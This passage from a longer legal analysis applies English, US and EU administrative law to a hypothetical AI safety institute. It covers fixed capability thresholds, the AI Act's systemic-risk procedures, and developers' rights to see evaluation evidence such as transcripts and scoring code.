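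Viscount Dilhorne agreed with the result but thought it somewhat pointless to require officials to consider applications that were bound to fail under their policy, although applicants could ask them to change it. Under a later judgment, quoted in the digest *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Board of Trade*, a public body must let people argue for a new policy and also be open to departing from its existing policy in a particular case.

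In the invented case, the limit of half resembles the £25 rule. The developer would need evidence that nobody at the institute was willing to consider an exception. An instruction to staff to refuse every model over the limit without reading further would be strong evidence. So would a refusal letter that gave the score but did not address the developer's proposal to release the model only to selected customers. A record of no exceptions would be weaker evidence, because every earlier applicant may have had a poor case. Whether half is a scientifically sound limit is a separate question.

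Suppose the developer had also retrained the model after the test and offered new results. In *ex parte Venables* (1997), the Home Secretary had set a minimum of 15 years' detention for two boys who had committed murder at age ten, under a policy that ruled out considering their later development. The House of Lords held the policy unlawful because he had a duty to consider that development. An institute that refused on principle to consider any change since the first test would risk the same ruling.

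The developer would have a much weaker case if Parliament had written the limit into the statute. The institute would then have no discretion to fetter, and the developer could argue only that the institute had misread the statute or measured the model wrongly. The Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in *R (Sayaniya) v Upper Tribunal* (2016) about mandatory refusals under the Immigration Rules. Ministers must lay those Rules before Parliament, which gives them a status that guidance on an institute's website would not have.

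### The compute threshold in the AI Act

The AI Act combines a fixed number with a right to contest it. Providers may dispute the Act's presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 operations of training compute, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The EU legislature chose that number, so the Commission does not fetter its discretion by starting from it. The Commission's judgment comes in at the third and fourth steps of the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 52*:

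1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will.
2. With the notification, the provider may submit arguments that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
3. The Commission examines the arguments. If it finds them insufficiently substantiated, it rejects them and the model keeps its classification.
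4. Separately, the Commission may designate a model using the criteria in Annex XIII, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Hannes Snellman, a law firm, reproduces this part of the text.

A model can therefore exceed the threshold without being classified, or be classified despite falling below it. Under Article 51, the Commission can also amend the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, as the technology changes.

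The Commission's guidelines make the exception hard to use. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the provider has to supply the evidence, and showing that safeguards reduce the risk is not enough. A provider might argue that the Commission has fettered its discretion by ruling out a whole class of argument. The Commission would answer that Article 52 concerns the model's own characteristics, while Article 55 deals with safeguards separately. That reading is reasonable, but the boundary becomes unclear if a developer has trained the safeguard into the model. No EU court appears to have ruled on the point.

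A provider that fails to rebut the presumption under Article 52 takes on extra duties but can still sell its model. The developer in the invented case cannot release its model at all, so a court would have more reason to insist on a real opportunity for exceptions there.

### Adopting another body's conclusion

In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), a company wanted to dig gravel from good farmland in Surrey. The Minister of Housing dismissed its planning appeal, saying he would not release such land unless the Minister of Agriculture dropped his opposition. The High Court quashed the decision. The Minister of Housing could give his colleague's view great weight, but he had in effect let his colleague decide the appeal, which Parliament had not authorised.

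An institute that automatically refused any model that CAISI considered dangerous would make the same mistake. It could lawfully use CAISI's report as evidence, and might have to if the developer had given CAISI better access. But it would need to check whether CAISI tested the same version of the model and whether the result answered the question in the institute's own statute. For example, CAISI may have tested the model without its safeguards, while the developer wants a certificate for a version that has them.

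The same reasoning applies to a private auditor's report. The institute may adopt the auditor's conclusion after considering the developer's objections, but it cannot treat the report as conclusive. In the EU, *Meroni* also limits how much discretion the Commission can delegate to outside bodies.

Medicines regulators can rely on one another without giving up the final decision. Since January 2024 the British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, has run a faster procedure for medicines that the American FDA or other trusted foreign regulators have approved. The agency can still refuse a medicine if it finds the evidence inadequate.

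Pressure can also come from within government. In *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), a man facing deportation alleged that an immigration appeals board had rejected his case because the US Attorney General had put his name on a confidential list of "unsavory characters". The Attorney General's regulations required the board to use its own judgment. The Supreme Court held that the Attorney General could not dictate the board's decision while those regulations remained in force, and that the man should have a chance to prove his claim. If future regulations gave a certification decision to CAISI's scientists, the Commerce Secretary would face the same restriction until he changed the regulations.

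### Promises in access agreements

A public body can also fetter itself by contract. The trustees in *Ayr Harbour v Oswald* (1883) had a statutory power to take land for a Scottish harbour. To reduce the compensation they owed one landowner, they offered never to build anything that would cut off his remaining land from the water. The House of Lords held that they could not bind themselves and their successors in this way, because Parliament had given them the power so that they could use the land as the harbour required.

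Suppose the developer in the invented case had offered early access to its model, and in return the institute had promised never to refuse a certificate over network attacks. The developer could not rely on that promise to stop the institute from refusing after a bad test.

Most terms of an access agreement do not raise this problem. In *Birkdale District Electric Supply v Southport Corporation* (1926), the House of Lords upheld an electricity company's promise not to charge more than the neighbouring town did, because the promise was compatible with the company's statutory purposes. An institute could likewise promise to protect source code, to report within 30 days or to delete its copy of a model. A promise to tell nobody the results would be riskier, because it might prevent the institute from acting on them or warning ministers.

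The British AI Security Institute has no power to refuse a release, so it has less discretion that a promise could restrict, but ministers have powers over some AI companies. In *The Amphitrite* (1921), the wartime government promised Swedish shipowners that their vessel could leave a British port if it carried an approved cargo, then detained it. The High Court held that the government could not limit its future executive action by such a promise. Later judges and academics have questioned how far that ruling extends, because ordinary government contracts are enforceable.

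In the United States, the government may have to pay for breaking a promise even when it keeps the power to do so. *United States v. Winstar* (1996) concerned savings institutions that had taken over failing competitors after federal regulators promised them favourable accounting treatment. Congress then ended that treatment, and the Supreme Court held the government liable for breach of contract, although Congress remained free to change the law. An American agency wanting to avoid such claims would expressly reserve its powers, as Lutnick did when he lifted the export controls on Anthropic's models.

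The Commission does not fetter its discretion when it makes a provider's commitments binding under Article 93 of the AI Act, because the legislature gave it that power. But the article does not specify when the Commission may reopen the matter. The equivalent provision in EU competition law lets it reopen a case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its commitments or the company supplied misleading information. The Commission would be wise to put similar terms into any decision about an AI model, because later tests may reveal abilities that were unknown when it accepted the commitments.

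### Keeping to a published policy

Developers will more often accuse a safety body of inconsistency than of rigidity. English courts require a public body to follow its published policy unless it has a good reason to depart from it. In *R (Lumba) v Home Secretary* (2011), the published policy favoured releasing foreign prisoners at the end of their sentences while the government considered deporting them, but officials secretly applied a near-total ban on release. The Supreme Court held the resulting detentions unlawful, although the two claimants received only nominal damages because the government could lawfully have detained them anyway. An institute that published a limit of half but privately told its staff to refuse at four in ten would breach the same principle.

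A promise to particular people can create a stronger claim, known as a legitimate expectation. Pamela Coughlan, who was severely disabled, agreed in 1993 to move to a new National Health Service facility in Exeter after the health authority promised her and a few other patients a home for life. Five years later the authority decided to close it. In *ex parte Coughlan* (1999), the Court of Appeal held that breaking the promise would be so unfair that it would amount to an abuse of power, because the authority had shown no overriding public interest to justify it.

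A developer would need a similarly clear and unqualified assurance, such as a letter stating that the institute would judge its model by a named version of the test. General guidance would seldom be enough. Even with the letter, the developer might lose if new evidence revealed a serious danger. In 1990 the High Court considered a British ban on oral snuff that affected a manufacturer which had opened a factory in Scotland with government grants. The judges held that the government's earlier encouragement could not prevent a minister from acting on new medical advice, though they quashed the ban because the consultation was flawed.

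Under *Ayr Harbour*, a body cannot permanently sign away a statutory power. *Coughlan* leaves that rule in place but requires the body to justify using the power against someone to whom it made a fair promise. Courts require more justification when few people relied on the promise and the body is breaking it mainly for financial reasons, and less when public safety is at stake.

Under EU law, the Commission also limits its own discretion when it publishes guidelines, as the Court of Justice held in *Dansk Rørindustri v Commission* (2005), a case about fines on a cartel of pipe manufacturers. If the Commission departs from its guidelines without good reason, it may breach the principles of equal treatment and legitimate expectations. A provider could make this argument if the Commission rejected its Article 52 submission for a reason that contradicted the 2025 guidelines.

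### The American rule on changing position

US federal courts treat inconsistency as a possible sign of arbitrary decision-making. Under *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), an agency may change its policy if it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons, and it need not prove the new policy better than the old one. It must also consider serious reliance interests, which arise when people have reasonably arranged their affairs around the old policy. How strictly courts should review such changes is, according to Vester (2025), one of the most contested questions in administrative law.

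In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to facts much like those of the invented case. Companies needed the FDA's permission to sell flavoured liquid for e-cigarettes, and they claimed that the agency had changed its standard after they applied. Under a 2009 statute, the FDA must refuse a new tobacco product unless the applicant shows that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The agency weighs the chance that smokers will switch or quit against the chance that other people, particularly the young, will start.

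The FDA brought e-cigarettes under this system in 2016 and gave manufacturers of existing products until September 2020 to apply. In the meantime, it described the evidence it wanted through draft documents, guidance and public meetings. Howe reports in *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute* that two companies, Triton and Vapetasia, applied to sell flavoured liquids with names such as "Rainbow Road" and "Crème Brulee". The FDA refused in 2021, saying that the flavours attracted young people and that it had found no evidence of a benefit to adult smokers. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, called this a "regulatory switcheroo" and set the refusals aside.

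The companies alleged four changes, which Hall, in *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages & White Lion Investments, L.L.C*, sets out in detail.

| Subject | The companies' complaint | Result in the Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific evidence | The FDA had indicated that long and expensive studies were unnecessary, then refused applications that lacked them | No change of position |
| Comparisons | The FDA had let applicants choose which products to compare, then faulted them for not comparing sweet flavours with tobacco flavour | No change of position |
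| Type of device | The FDA had given priority to action against cartridge products, then refused flavoured liquids for every device | No change of position |
| Marketing plans | The FDA had called plans to keep products away from young people "critical", then did not consider them | The FDA did not contest the change; the Court told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider whether the error mattered |

The justices were unanimous. Justice Alito wrote that the FDA's documents showed an agency "feeling its way toward a final stance" and that its refusals were consistent enough with those documents. The law firm Wiggin and Dana says the Fifth Circuit mistakenly read a firm position into ambiguous guidance full of caveats. Justice Sotomayor objected to Alito's description because, in her view, the FDA had reasonably left manufacturers some choice about what evidence to submit and had never suggested it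 would abandon the statutory standard.

According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025), the companies' argument about devices also failed because the Court held that a belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion is not a serious reliance interest. A developer that released a model because the regulator had not acted against similar models would have the same problem.

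Tentative guidance therefore gives a developer little protection. If the institute in the invented case had written that it "currently expects" to use a limit of half, it could probably apply a stricter one later without changing its position. The developer would be much better off with a flat statement that models below half will pass.

The dispute over marketing plans helps developers more. An AI developer might submit a plan to vet customers and watch for misuse because the institute had told applicants that such plans were critical. If the institute then decided from the test score alone, it would repeat the error that the FDA conceded. The FDA argued that reading the companies' plans would have made no difference, because it had later refused other applicants with very similar ones. The companies replied that the error could be harmless only if the law required the FDA to refuse them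 anyway. According to Hall, the Court thought both sides had gone too far. A new institute with few past decisions would find it harder to prove that reading a plan would not have changed its decision.

### When a threshold needs notice and comment

An American court can also set aside a sensible threshold because the agency adopted it by the wrong procedure. Under the APA, an agency making a binding rule must normally publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them. General statements of policy are exempt. To tell the two apart, courts ask whether the agency has imposed rights or obligations and whether its officials remain genuinely free to depart from the standard. Agencies can also develop standards gradually through individual decisions, as the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Chenery* (1947).

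The FDA set an "action level" of 20 parts per billion for aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould, in corn. In *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit held that the agency had treated the number as binding and so should have invited public comments. The court relied partly on the fact that producers had to obtain an exception to exceed it. A procedure for exceptions can therefore be evidence of a binding rule in America, whereas in England it helps a public body show that it has kept an open mind.

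The Supreme Court left this issue open in *Wages*, and the same appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, took it up in *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026). Seven groups of petitioners challenged refusals based on the FDA's demand for evidence that a flavoured product helped smokers more than a tobacco-flavoured one. They relied on two internal memoranda that, they said, required staff to refuse any menthol application without such evidence. They also cited refusals covering more than 1.2 million flavoured products. The FDA had authorised 45 of more than six million products of all kinds.

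On 19 August 2026 the court ruled for the companies. It thought it implausible that more than a million refusals had rested on materially identical facts, and concluded that staff were ticking a box. The FDA had therefore made a binding rule for an unlimited group of future applicants without the required procedure. Keller and Heckman's *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials, Reinforces APA Limits on Informal Adjudication* (2026), written by the companies' own lawyers, acknowledges that the court did not reject the standard on its merits or allow the products to be sold, and that the FDA may adopt the same standard again after inviting comments.

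The ruling is open to dispute. According to FDA Law Blog, the same court had called the same standard "a balancing test, not a ban" in *VDX Distro v. FDA* earlier in 2026. That case was decided on a definition in the tobacco statute, so the two rulings don't strictly conflict, but they describe the FDA's practice very differently. The FDA also maintained that it had assessed NicQuid's application individually. Other appeals courts don't have to follow the Fifth Circuit.

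If Congress created the institute in the invented case, and staff had to refuse every model over the limit, the institute should first invite comments on the limit. A developer would have less evidence of a fixed practice than the e-cigarette companies did, since only a few companies build frontier models and the institute might decide a dozen cases a year. Internal instructions to staff would matter more than statistics. The NSA's classified threshold for "covered frontier models" is harder to challenge on this ground, because the scheme is voluntary and the APA exempts military and foreign affairs functions from notice and comment.

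### Predictable limits for changing models

Someone could argue from these cases that no safety body can set a lawful and useful limit:

1. Developers need to know the limit before they spend heavily on a model.
2. Models improve, so a test that identifies the dangerous ones this year may not do so next year.
3. Courts expect a body to follow its published policy and to explain any change.
4. Courts also expect it to consider exceptions.
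5. A fixed limit will therefore become useless or unlawfully rigid, and a flexible one will be unpredictable.

The conclusion does not follow. Developers need warning of changes more than a permanent limit, so a body can update its test for future applications. The third and fourth premises are compatible if the published policy provides for exceptions, because a body that considers making an exception is then following its policy.

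One remaining problem is that the body may discover, while an application is pending, that its test misses a serious danger. It would have good grounds to change the test at once, but this would disadvantage the developer in a way it could not have foreseen. Another problem is that exceptions are expensive to administer and favour companies that can afford lawyers and extra experiments. Each exception also gives the next applicant an argument for equal treatment.

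Careful drafting can deal with most of this. The institute in the invented case might publish the following policy:

1. The institute will normally refuse a certificate to a model that succeeds in more than half of the runs of the current test. A model that succeeds in exactly half passes.
2. The institute will consider evidence that the result overstates the danger or that a narrower release would reduce it. A named official will decide whether to make an exception and will give written reasons.
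3. The institute will use results from other governments and from auditors as evidence but will reach its own conclusion.
4. The institute will announce changes to the test three months in advance and will judge pending applications by the old test, unless it finds a serious new danger. In that case it will explain the change and let the applicant submit further evidence.
5. No access agreement limits the institute's power to refuse, suspend or withdraw a certificate.

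Under this policy, the institute would presume that it should refuse the model that succeeded in six of ten runs, but it would have to read the developer's evidence before deciding. An American institute would be legally safer if it adopted the whole policy, including the exceptions, through notice and comment. If staff never looked beyond the score, the word "normally" would not protect the institute, because the Fifth Circuit gives more weight to what an agency does than to the label it uses.

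## Procedural fairness: notice, evidence and secret tests

A right to argue for an exception is worth little if the developer cannot find out what evidence it has to answer. Procedural fairness is a public body's duty to treat people properly while it makes a decision, whatever the decision turns out to be. Americans call the constitutional version due process, and EU law includes it in the right to good administration. For an AI safety body, the duty would have five parts:

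1. It warns the developer in good time that it may decide against it.
2. It discloses the evidence and reasoning behind the proposed decision.
3. It lets the developer answer, in writing or at a hearing, and considers the answer.
4. The people who decide have no stake in the outcome and have not already made up their minds.
5. It gives reasons for the final decision.

How much procedural fairness a court requires depends on what the developer stands to lose. In *McInnes v Onslow-Fane* (1978), which concerned a boxing manager's licence, the High Court held that a licensing body owes less to a new applicant than to someone whose licence it takes away. The US Constitution makes a similar distinction, guaranteeing due process only when the government deprives someone of life, liberty or property. A developer probably has a property interest in a certificate it already holds, but an applicant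 has one only if the statute entitles every model that meets the standard to a certificate.

Once due process applies, American courts use the test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits. They weigh three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk of a mistaken decision and the likely value of further safeguards; and the government's interest, including the burden of providing those safeguards.

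### *Eisai* and the working model

The English case closest to a dispute over an AI evaluation concerned a spreadsheet. The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE) advised the National Health Service on which treatments were worth their cost, and the health service had to fund those NICE recommended. In November 2006, NICE recommended a group of Alzheimer's drugs for moderately severe but not mild disease. Eisai, which held the British licence for one of the drugs, donepezil, challenged the guidance.

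NICE had relied on an economic model built by a research centre in Southampton, which estimated what the health service would pay for each extra year of life, adjusted for quality. In the High Court judgment, *Eisai Ltd. v The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence*, Dobbs (2007) explains that NICE generally accepted about £20,000 and rarely went above £30,000. The first estimate for donepezil was about £94,000. More favourable assumptions reduced it to about £54,000, and limiting treatment to moderate disease reduced it to between £31,000 and £38,000. The result depended on the assumptions, which Eisai wanted to test.

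NICE gave Eisai only a "read-only" copy of the model. The company could follow the formulas and watch the calculation run, but it could not do a sensitivity analysis, which involves changing the inputs to see how much the result changes. NICE said that Southampton owned the model and had supplied it in confidence. It also pointed out that Eisai had about 70 pages explaining the model, that usually only about two members of NICE's own committee saw a working version, and that no company had made this complaint in earlier appraisals. Eisai had also turned down the first offer of a read-only copy. Mrs Justice Dobbs ruled for NICE, largely because Eisai had submitted detailed criticism without the working version.

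The Court of Appeal reversed her decision in May 2008. In extracts in the digest *Eisai Ltd, Regina (on the Application of) v National Institute for Health*, Lord Justice Richards accepted that NICE was already remarkably open, but thought this "cuts both ways" because it underlined the importance of the exercise. The read-only copy put companies at a significant disadvantage in challenging something central to the appraisal. NICE had estimated that disclosure would add two or three months, but he held that courts should be very slow to let such administrative considerations override fairness. The confidentiality argument failed partly because the government had commissioned and paid for the model, according to Casemine's *Eisai Ltd, R (on the application of) v. National Institute for Health*.

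The ruling gave Eisai a chance to comment but did not make NICE recommend the drug. After the House of Lords ended NICE's attempt to appeal, NICE had 14 days to disclose the working model, and the companies and other interested parties then had 42 days to respond, according to Pharmafile's *Alzheimer's companies hope renewed by House of Lords*. Longworth and Wailoo (2009), in *Donepezil, Rivastigmine, Galantamine and Memantine for the Treatment of Alzheimer's Disease*, reviewed the comments for NICE and agreed that the model needed four corrections. Two of the errors were using the rate at which patients entered full-time care as a probability and confusing differences between patients with uncertainty about the evidence.

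The corrections changed the estimate for donepezil in mild disease from about £64,000 to between £51,700 and £77,500, depending on the patient's age. That was still far too high, and NICE kept its restriction in June 2009, as Pharmafile's *NICE defies pressure and keeps restrictions on Alzheimer's* (2009) reported. Disclosure had uncovered errors that NICE's own checks had missed, but none changed the outcome. The process also took longer than NICE had predicted. BioCentury's *Aricept donepezil regulatory update* (2009) dates the release of the working model to November 2008, seven months before the decision.

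Later cases refined the principle. In the first *Servier* case (2009), NICE had withheld an economic model altogether because it had promised the model's owner confidentiality. According to *Health technology appraisal and the courts* (Syrett, 2011), the High Court required NICE to press the owner for permission to disclose it. Bristol-Myers Squibb lost a similar claim the same year because it had written the original model and could run alternative assumptions itself, even though NICE had not released its modified version.

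The EU's Court of Justice reached much the same result in *Commission v UPS* (2019). The Commission had blocked UPS's takeover of a rival delivery company, TNT, relying partly on a statistical model of future prices. It discussed earlier versions of the model with UPS but never showed it the final one. The Court upheld the annulment of the decision, though by then another company had bought TNT. UPS had to show only that it might have defended itself better if it had seen the final model, not that it would have changed the Commission's mind.

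### What a developer would need to see

In the invented case, the institute might tell the developer only that its model had succeeded in six of ten runs. The developer could not check that figure without seeing more of the evaluation.

| Material | What the developer could check | Main risk of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and task descriptions | Whether the task measures a dangerous skill, and whether the instructions gave away too much | The developer trains its next model on them |
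| Transcripts of the runs | Whether each success was genuine | They may contain working attack methods |
| Scoring code | Whether the institute counted successes correctly and consistently | The developer learns how to pass without making the model safer |
| Test settings, such as tools, time limits and safeguards | Whether the test resembles the product that the developer wants to release | Usually small |
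| The simulated network | Whether its defences were unrealistically weak | The institute may have to build a new one |

A single scoring error could matter. Suppose the scoring code recorded a success in one run when the model had guessed the name of the target file. If that run had been scored as a failure, the model would have succeeded in five of ten runs, which is exactly the limit. A summary of the results would not reveal the mistake, but a transcript might.

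On the reasoning in *Eisai*, an English court would probably require the institute to disclose the settings and at least some of the transcripts, because the test was central to the refusal. The developer's position differs from Bristol-Myers Squibb's because the developer can run its own model as often as it likes but cannot repeat the institute's test without the tasks and the scoring code. But if the institute tested the model on the developer's servers, the developer may already have the transcripts, and a court would then see less unfairness in the institute's refusal to provide them.

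American courts have required agencies to disclose their test methods when making general rules. In *Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the EPA had used emissions tests to set pollution limits for new cement plants, but it published the details of those tests only after adopting the limits. The D.C. Circuit sent the rule back because manufacturers had not had a proper chance to criticise the methods, and the agency had not answered the criticisms they did make. The court upheld the limits two years later, after the EPA had responded.

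The same court applied the principle to partial secrecy in *American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008), when it held that the FCC had to disclose for comment the pages it had blacked out in studies of radio interference. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court and now a Supreme Court justice, wrote separately that the *Portland Cement* doctrine had no basis in the text of the APA. The doctrine survives, but the present Supreme Court might narrow it. The doctrine would also apply more naturally to the institute's general limit of half than to its refusal of one certificate. The APA requires little disclosure for an individual refusal, so an American developer would rely more on due process and on whatever the institute's statute required.

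### Hidden tests and dangerous answers

A safety body has a much better reason for secrecy than NICE had, because an AI test can stop working once developers know the tasks, whereas NICE's spreadsheet would give the same result whoever had read it. Developers can train a model to pass the known tasks while it remains dangerous in slightly different circumstances. This can also happen unintentionally, since leaked tasks can end up in the training data of many models.

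Disclosing a test after it has been run cannot affect the result already obtained, but it spoils the test for later models. An institute therefore could not fairly refuse all disclosure on the ground that the developer would cheat on a test it has already taken. It would have to explain how disclosure would harm future testing and show why even partial disclosure would cause that harm.

The danger of disclosing harmful information depends on who receives it. A transcript of a successful network attack would be useful to a criminal, but the developer already has the model that produced it. The main risk in giving the developer the transcript is that it leaks or appears in a public court file. The case for secrecy is much stronger when the material contains something the developer does not have, such as classified information about an unpatched weakness in government systems.

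Each possible compromise would leave the developer at some disadvantage. The institute could provide a summary, which might be enough if the developer disputes the test's relevance. Syrett describes two Australian cases about how much a decision-maker must disclose. In one, an appeal court held that a drug committee should have warned Pfizer that it would treat the unexpectedly heavy use of another impotence drug as evidence about Viagra. But GlaxoSmithKline lost a case in which it knew the same committee's concern about wasted tablets and lacked only the details of some reports. A summary would not help much if the developer suspects a scoring error, because the developer would need the details.

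The institute could show everything to a few outside lawyers and experts who promised not to pass it on. English courts use such "confidentiality rings" in commercial cases, and American courts issue protective orders with a similar effect. The experts might find the false success in the invented case, but they could not discuss it freely with the developer's engineers, who know the model best. Independent experts on frontier models are also scarce, and many have worked for a competitor.

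Another option is to release the tasks used in a disputed test and replace them. The developer would get a full explanation and future tests would remain secret, but the institute would have to pay for new tasks and could no longer compare new models with old ones so easily. The institute could also rerun the test with changes the developer requested. NICE ran several sensitivity analyses at the drug companies' request and still lost in *Eisai*. A court might be more willing to accept this method for an AI test, because NICE had no comparable reason to keep its working model secret.

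In cases involving national security, English courts can sometimes hold a closed hearing, which the claimant and its own lawyers cannot attend. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, sees the secret evidence and argues for the claimant, but generally cannot discuss that evidence with the claimant. In *Home Secretary v AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords held that people under strict anti-terrorism controls must learn enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions. It is uncertain whether a company challenging an AI safety body's decision would have the same right, because the restrictions in *AF* came close to house arrest.

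Closed hearings also need a legal basis. The Justice and Security Act 2013 permits them in civil cases when disclosure would damage national security, so an institute could not use that Act merely to keep an ordinary test set secret. Secret evidence is also not always as important as the government suggests. In *Bank Mellat*, the Supreme Court held a closed hearing to consider a lower court's secret judgment. According to McNair International's *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury*, the judges found nothing in it that could have affected their reasoning.

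### Notice and urgency

That case was mainly about notice. In October 2009 the Treasury directed the whole British financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian commercial bank that it linked to Iran's nuclear programme. It did not warn the bank first. The direction took effect at once and could last 28 days without Parliament's approval.

In *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the Treasury had acted unfairly by issuing a direction against the bank without hearing from it first. A body that targets a particular person must normally give that person a chance to respond beforehand, unless a statute excludes the duty or a warning would be impractical or defeat the purpose of the measure. The bank could have rearranged its affairs just as easily after the direction as before it, so secrecy gained the Treasury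 nothing. The bank's right to go to court afterwards was no substitute for a prior hearing, because the harm began immediately. The three dissenting judges thought that Parliament had laid down a complete procedure and deliberately left out prior consultation.

A British minister with power to issue a directive like the US export directive of June 2026 would face the same rule. The US directive targeted one company, Anthropic, and took effect immediately. Anthropic had a phone call and 90 minutes, but by its own account the government did not explain the threat in detail, so it had little to respond to.

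How a developer distributes its model affects whether a warning would defeat the purpose of a restriction. If the developer hosts the model on its own servers, it can switch the model off later, so a few days' notice may do little harm. But a developer that plans to publish the model's weights could do so before the restriction took effect, and nobody could recall the copies. If its statute allowed this, the body could deal with that risk by ordering a short pause first and hearing the developer's case afterwards.

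Courts accept that authorities must sometimes act on a danger before holding a hearing. In *ex parte Pegasus Holdings* (1988), a British minister provisionally suspended permission for charter flights after Romanian pilots had failed flying tests. The High Court held that fairness required very little before an emergency suspension, although the operator was entitled to a fuller hearing later. The US Supreme Court had reached a similar conclusion in *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), holding that city officials could seize poultry they believed was rotten without a prior hearing, and that the owner could sue afterwards if the food had been sound.

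Discovering that an AI model can help users attack hospitals would justify suspending it immediately. The June directive is a closer case. If the jailbreak was as serious as the government believed, every hour of public access might have mattered. But the two sides disagreed about whether older models could do the same thing, which Anthropic's engineers and government testers could have checked within days. Even if urgency excused the lack of a hearing on 12 June, it is a much weaker excuse for withholding the evidence for the next 18 days.

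### *Ralls* and classified thresholds

American courts have ruled on how much evidence the government must share when it cites national security. In March 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four companies that were planning wind farms in Oregon. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which screens foreign takeovers, concluded that the purchase threatened national security, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell, though the company never saw the evidence.

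In *Ralls v CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the government had taken Ralls's property without due process. The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's action, but the judges still heard the claim that the procedure was unconstitutional. According to Justia's summary, *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments, et al* (2014), Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. It had no right to the classified evidence, and the court could not decide whether the sale threatened national security.

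The court also rejected the government's argument that Ralls lost its protection by completing the purchase without first using the voluntary screening procedure. By analogy, a developer that declined to join the voluntary testing scheme of June 2026 would keep its right to a fair procedure if the government later took action against its model.

That right is of limited use against a classified capability threshold. If the threshold is secret, a developer may have the complete transcript of every test and still be unable to argue that its model falls below it. Secret evidence is less of an obstacle when the rule is published, because the developer knows what it has to disprove. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, makes a similar criticism of the June executive order and contrasts its unpublished criteria with the published powers of the EU's AI Office.

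At present, a developer would struggle to bring a due process claim against the threshold, because designation as a "covered frontier model" does not by itself take anything away from the developer. That would change if Congress prohibited the release of models above the threshold. The developer could then rely on *FCC v. Fox* (2012), in which the Supreme Court set aside findings that television networks had broken indecency rules, because the FCC had not given them fair notice that brief swearing and nudity were forbidden. The government would answer that the FCC punished broadcasts after they aired, while a developer seeking approval can ask whether its model is above the threshold before releasing it.

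The June order partly allows this, since a developer may ask whether a model under development meets the designation. A yes-or-no answer would help the developer plan a release, but not show that the answer was wrong. Employees with security clearance, some of whom already take part in classified testing, could see the threshold and discuss it with officials, but they could not tell uncleared colleagues which abilities to remove. A better compromise would be to publish a general description of the forbidden capability, such as attacking a well-defended company network without human help, and classify only the tasks that measure it.

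### Article 94 of the AI Act

EU law gives providers of general-purpose models clearer procedural rights. Article 94 of the AI Act applies to them, with the necessary changes, Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on checking products already on the market. A provider facing a measure by the Commission therefore has the following rights:

- The Commission must state the exact grounds for the measure.
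- It must inform the provider without delay, and explain how and by when the provider can challenge the measure.
- It must first give the provider at least 10 working days to be heard, unless the matter is too urgent.
- If it acts urgently without a hearing, it must hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

Ten working days is short for a dispute about a complex evaluation, but it is a minimum. A provider that needed to rerun hundreds of tests could ask for more time and challenge the final measure if the Commission unreasonably refused. The urgency exception resembles those in English and American case law, with the advantage that the later hearing and review are compulsory.

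Article 94 does not expressly entitle a provider to see the evidence. A provider seeking access would rely on the *UPS* ruling and on Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives people access to their file, subject to legitimate confidentiality and business secrets. If the Commission restricted a model because of an evaluation whose final version the provider had never seen, it would repeat the mistake it made with UPS. The Commission could still argue that a hidden test set deserves more protection than a pricing model, and no EU court appears to have decided that point.

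The Act leaves further detail to implementing acts, secondary rules that the Commission adopts under member states' supervision. Article 92 provides for such rules on how the Commission conducts evaluations, and Article 101 provides for rules on procedural safeguards before it imposes a fine. Providers have most to gain from precise rules on access to transcripts and scoring code, which Article 94 does not mention. It is also unclear whether a request for access to a model is a "measure" that entitles the provider to 10 days' notice. Article 92 does require the Commission to state the legal basis, purpose and reasons for such a request.

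### Evaluators who depend on developers

A fair procedure also needs an impartial decision-maker. The English test, from *Porter v Magill* (2001), is whether a fair-minded and informed observer would conclude that there was a real possibility of bias, so a challenger does not have to prove actual favouritism. A direct financial interest disqualifies a judge automatically, as the House of Lords held in *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852) when it set aside rulings by a Lord Chancellor who owned shares in the canal company before him. An official who holds shares in the developer, or in its main rival, should likewise take no part in a decision on the developer's certificate.

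AI safety bodies depend on developers in less obvious ways. They recruit from the same small pool of engineers as developers, and some of their staff may hope to work for a developer later. Without legal powers, they also need a developer's goodwill to see its next model. A developer can easily withdraw access, as Anthropic did when it refused to submit Mythos 5.1 for British testing. RUSI says companies hesitate to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator, so an institute that relies on consent has a reason to avoid acting like a regulator.

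This kind of dependence would probably not invalidate a decision by itself. If it did, almost nobody with the necessary expertise could evaluate a frontier model. Medicines regulators collect much of their income from the companies they regulate. It is easier to defend when every applicant pays a fee fixed in advance, whatever the result. A payment from one developer that depended on a favourable evaluation would be indefensible.

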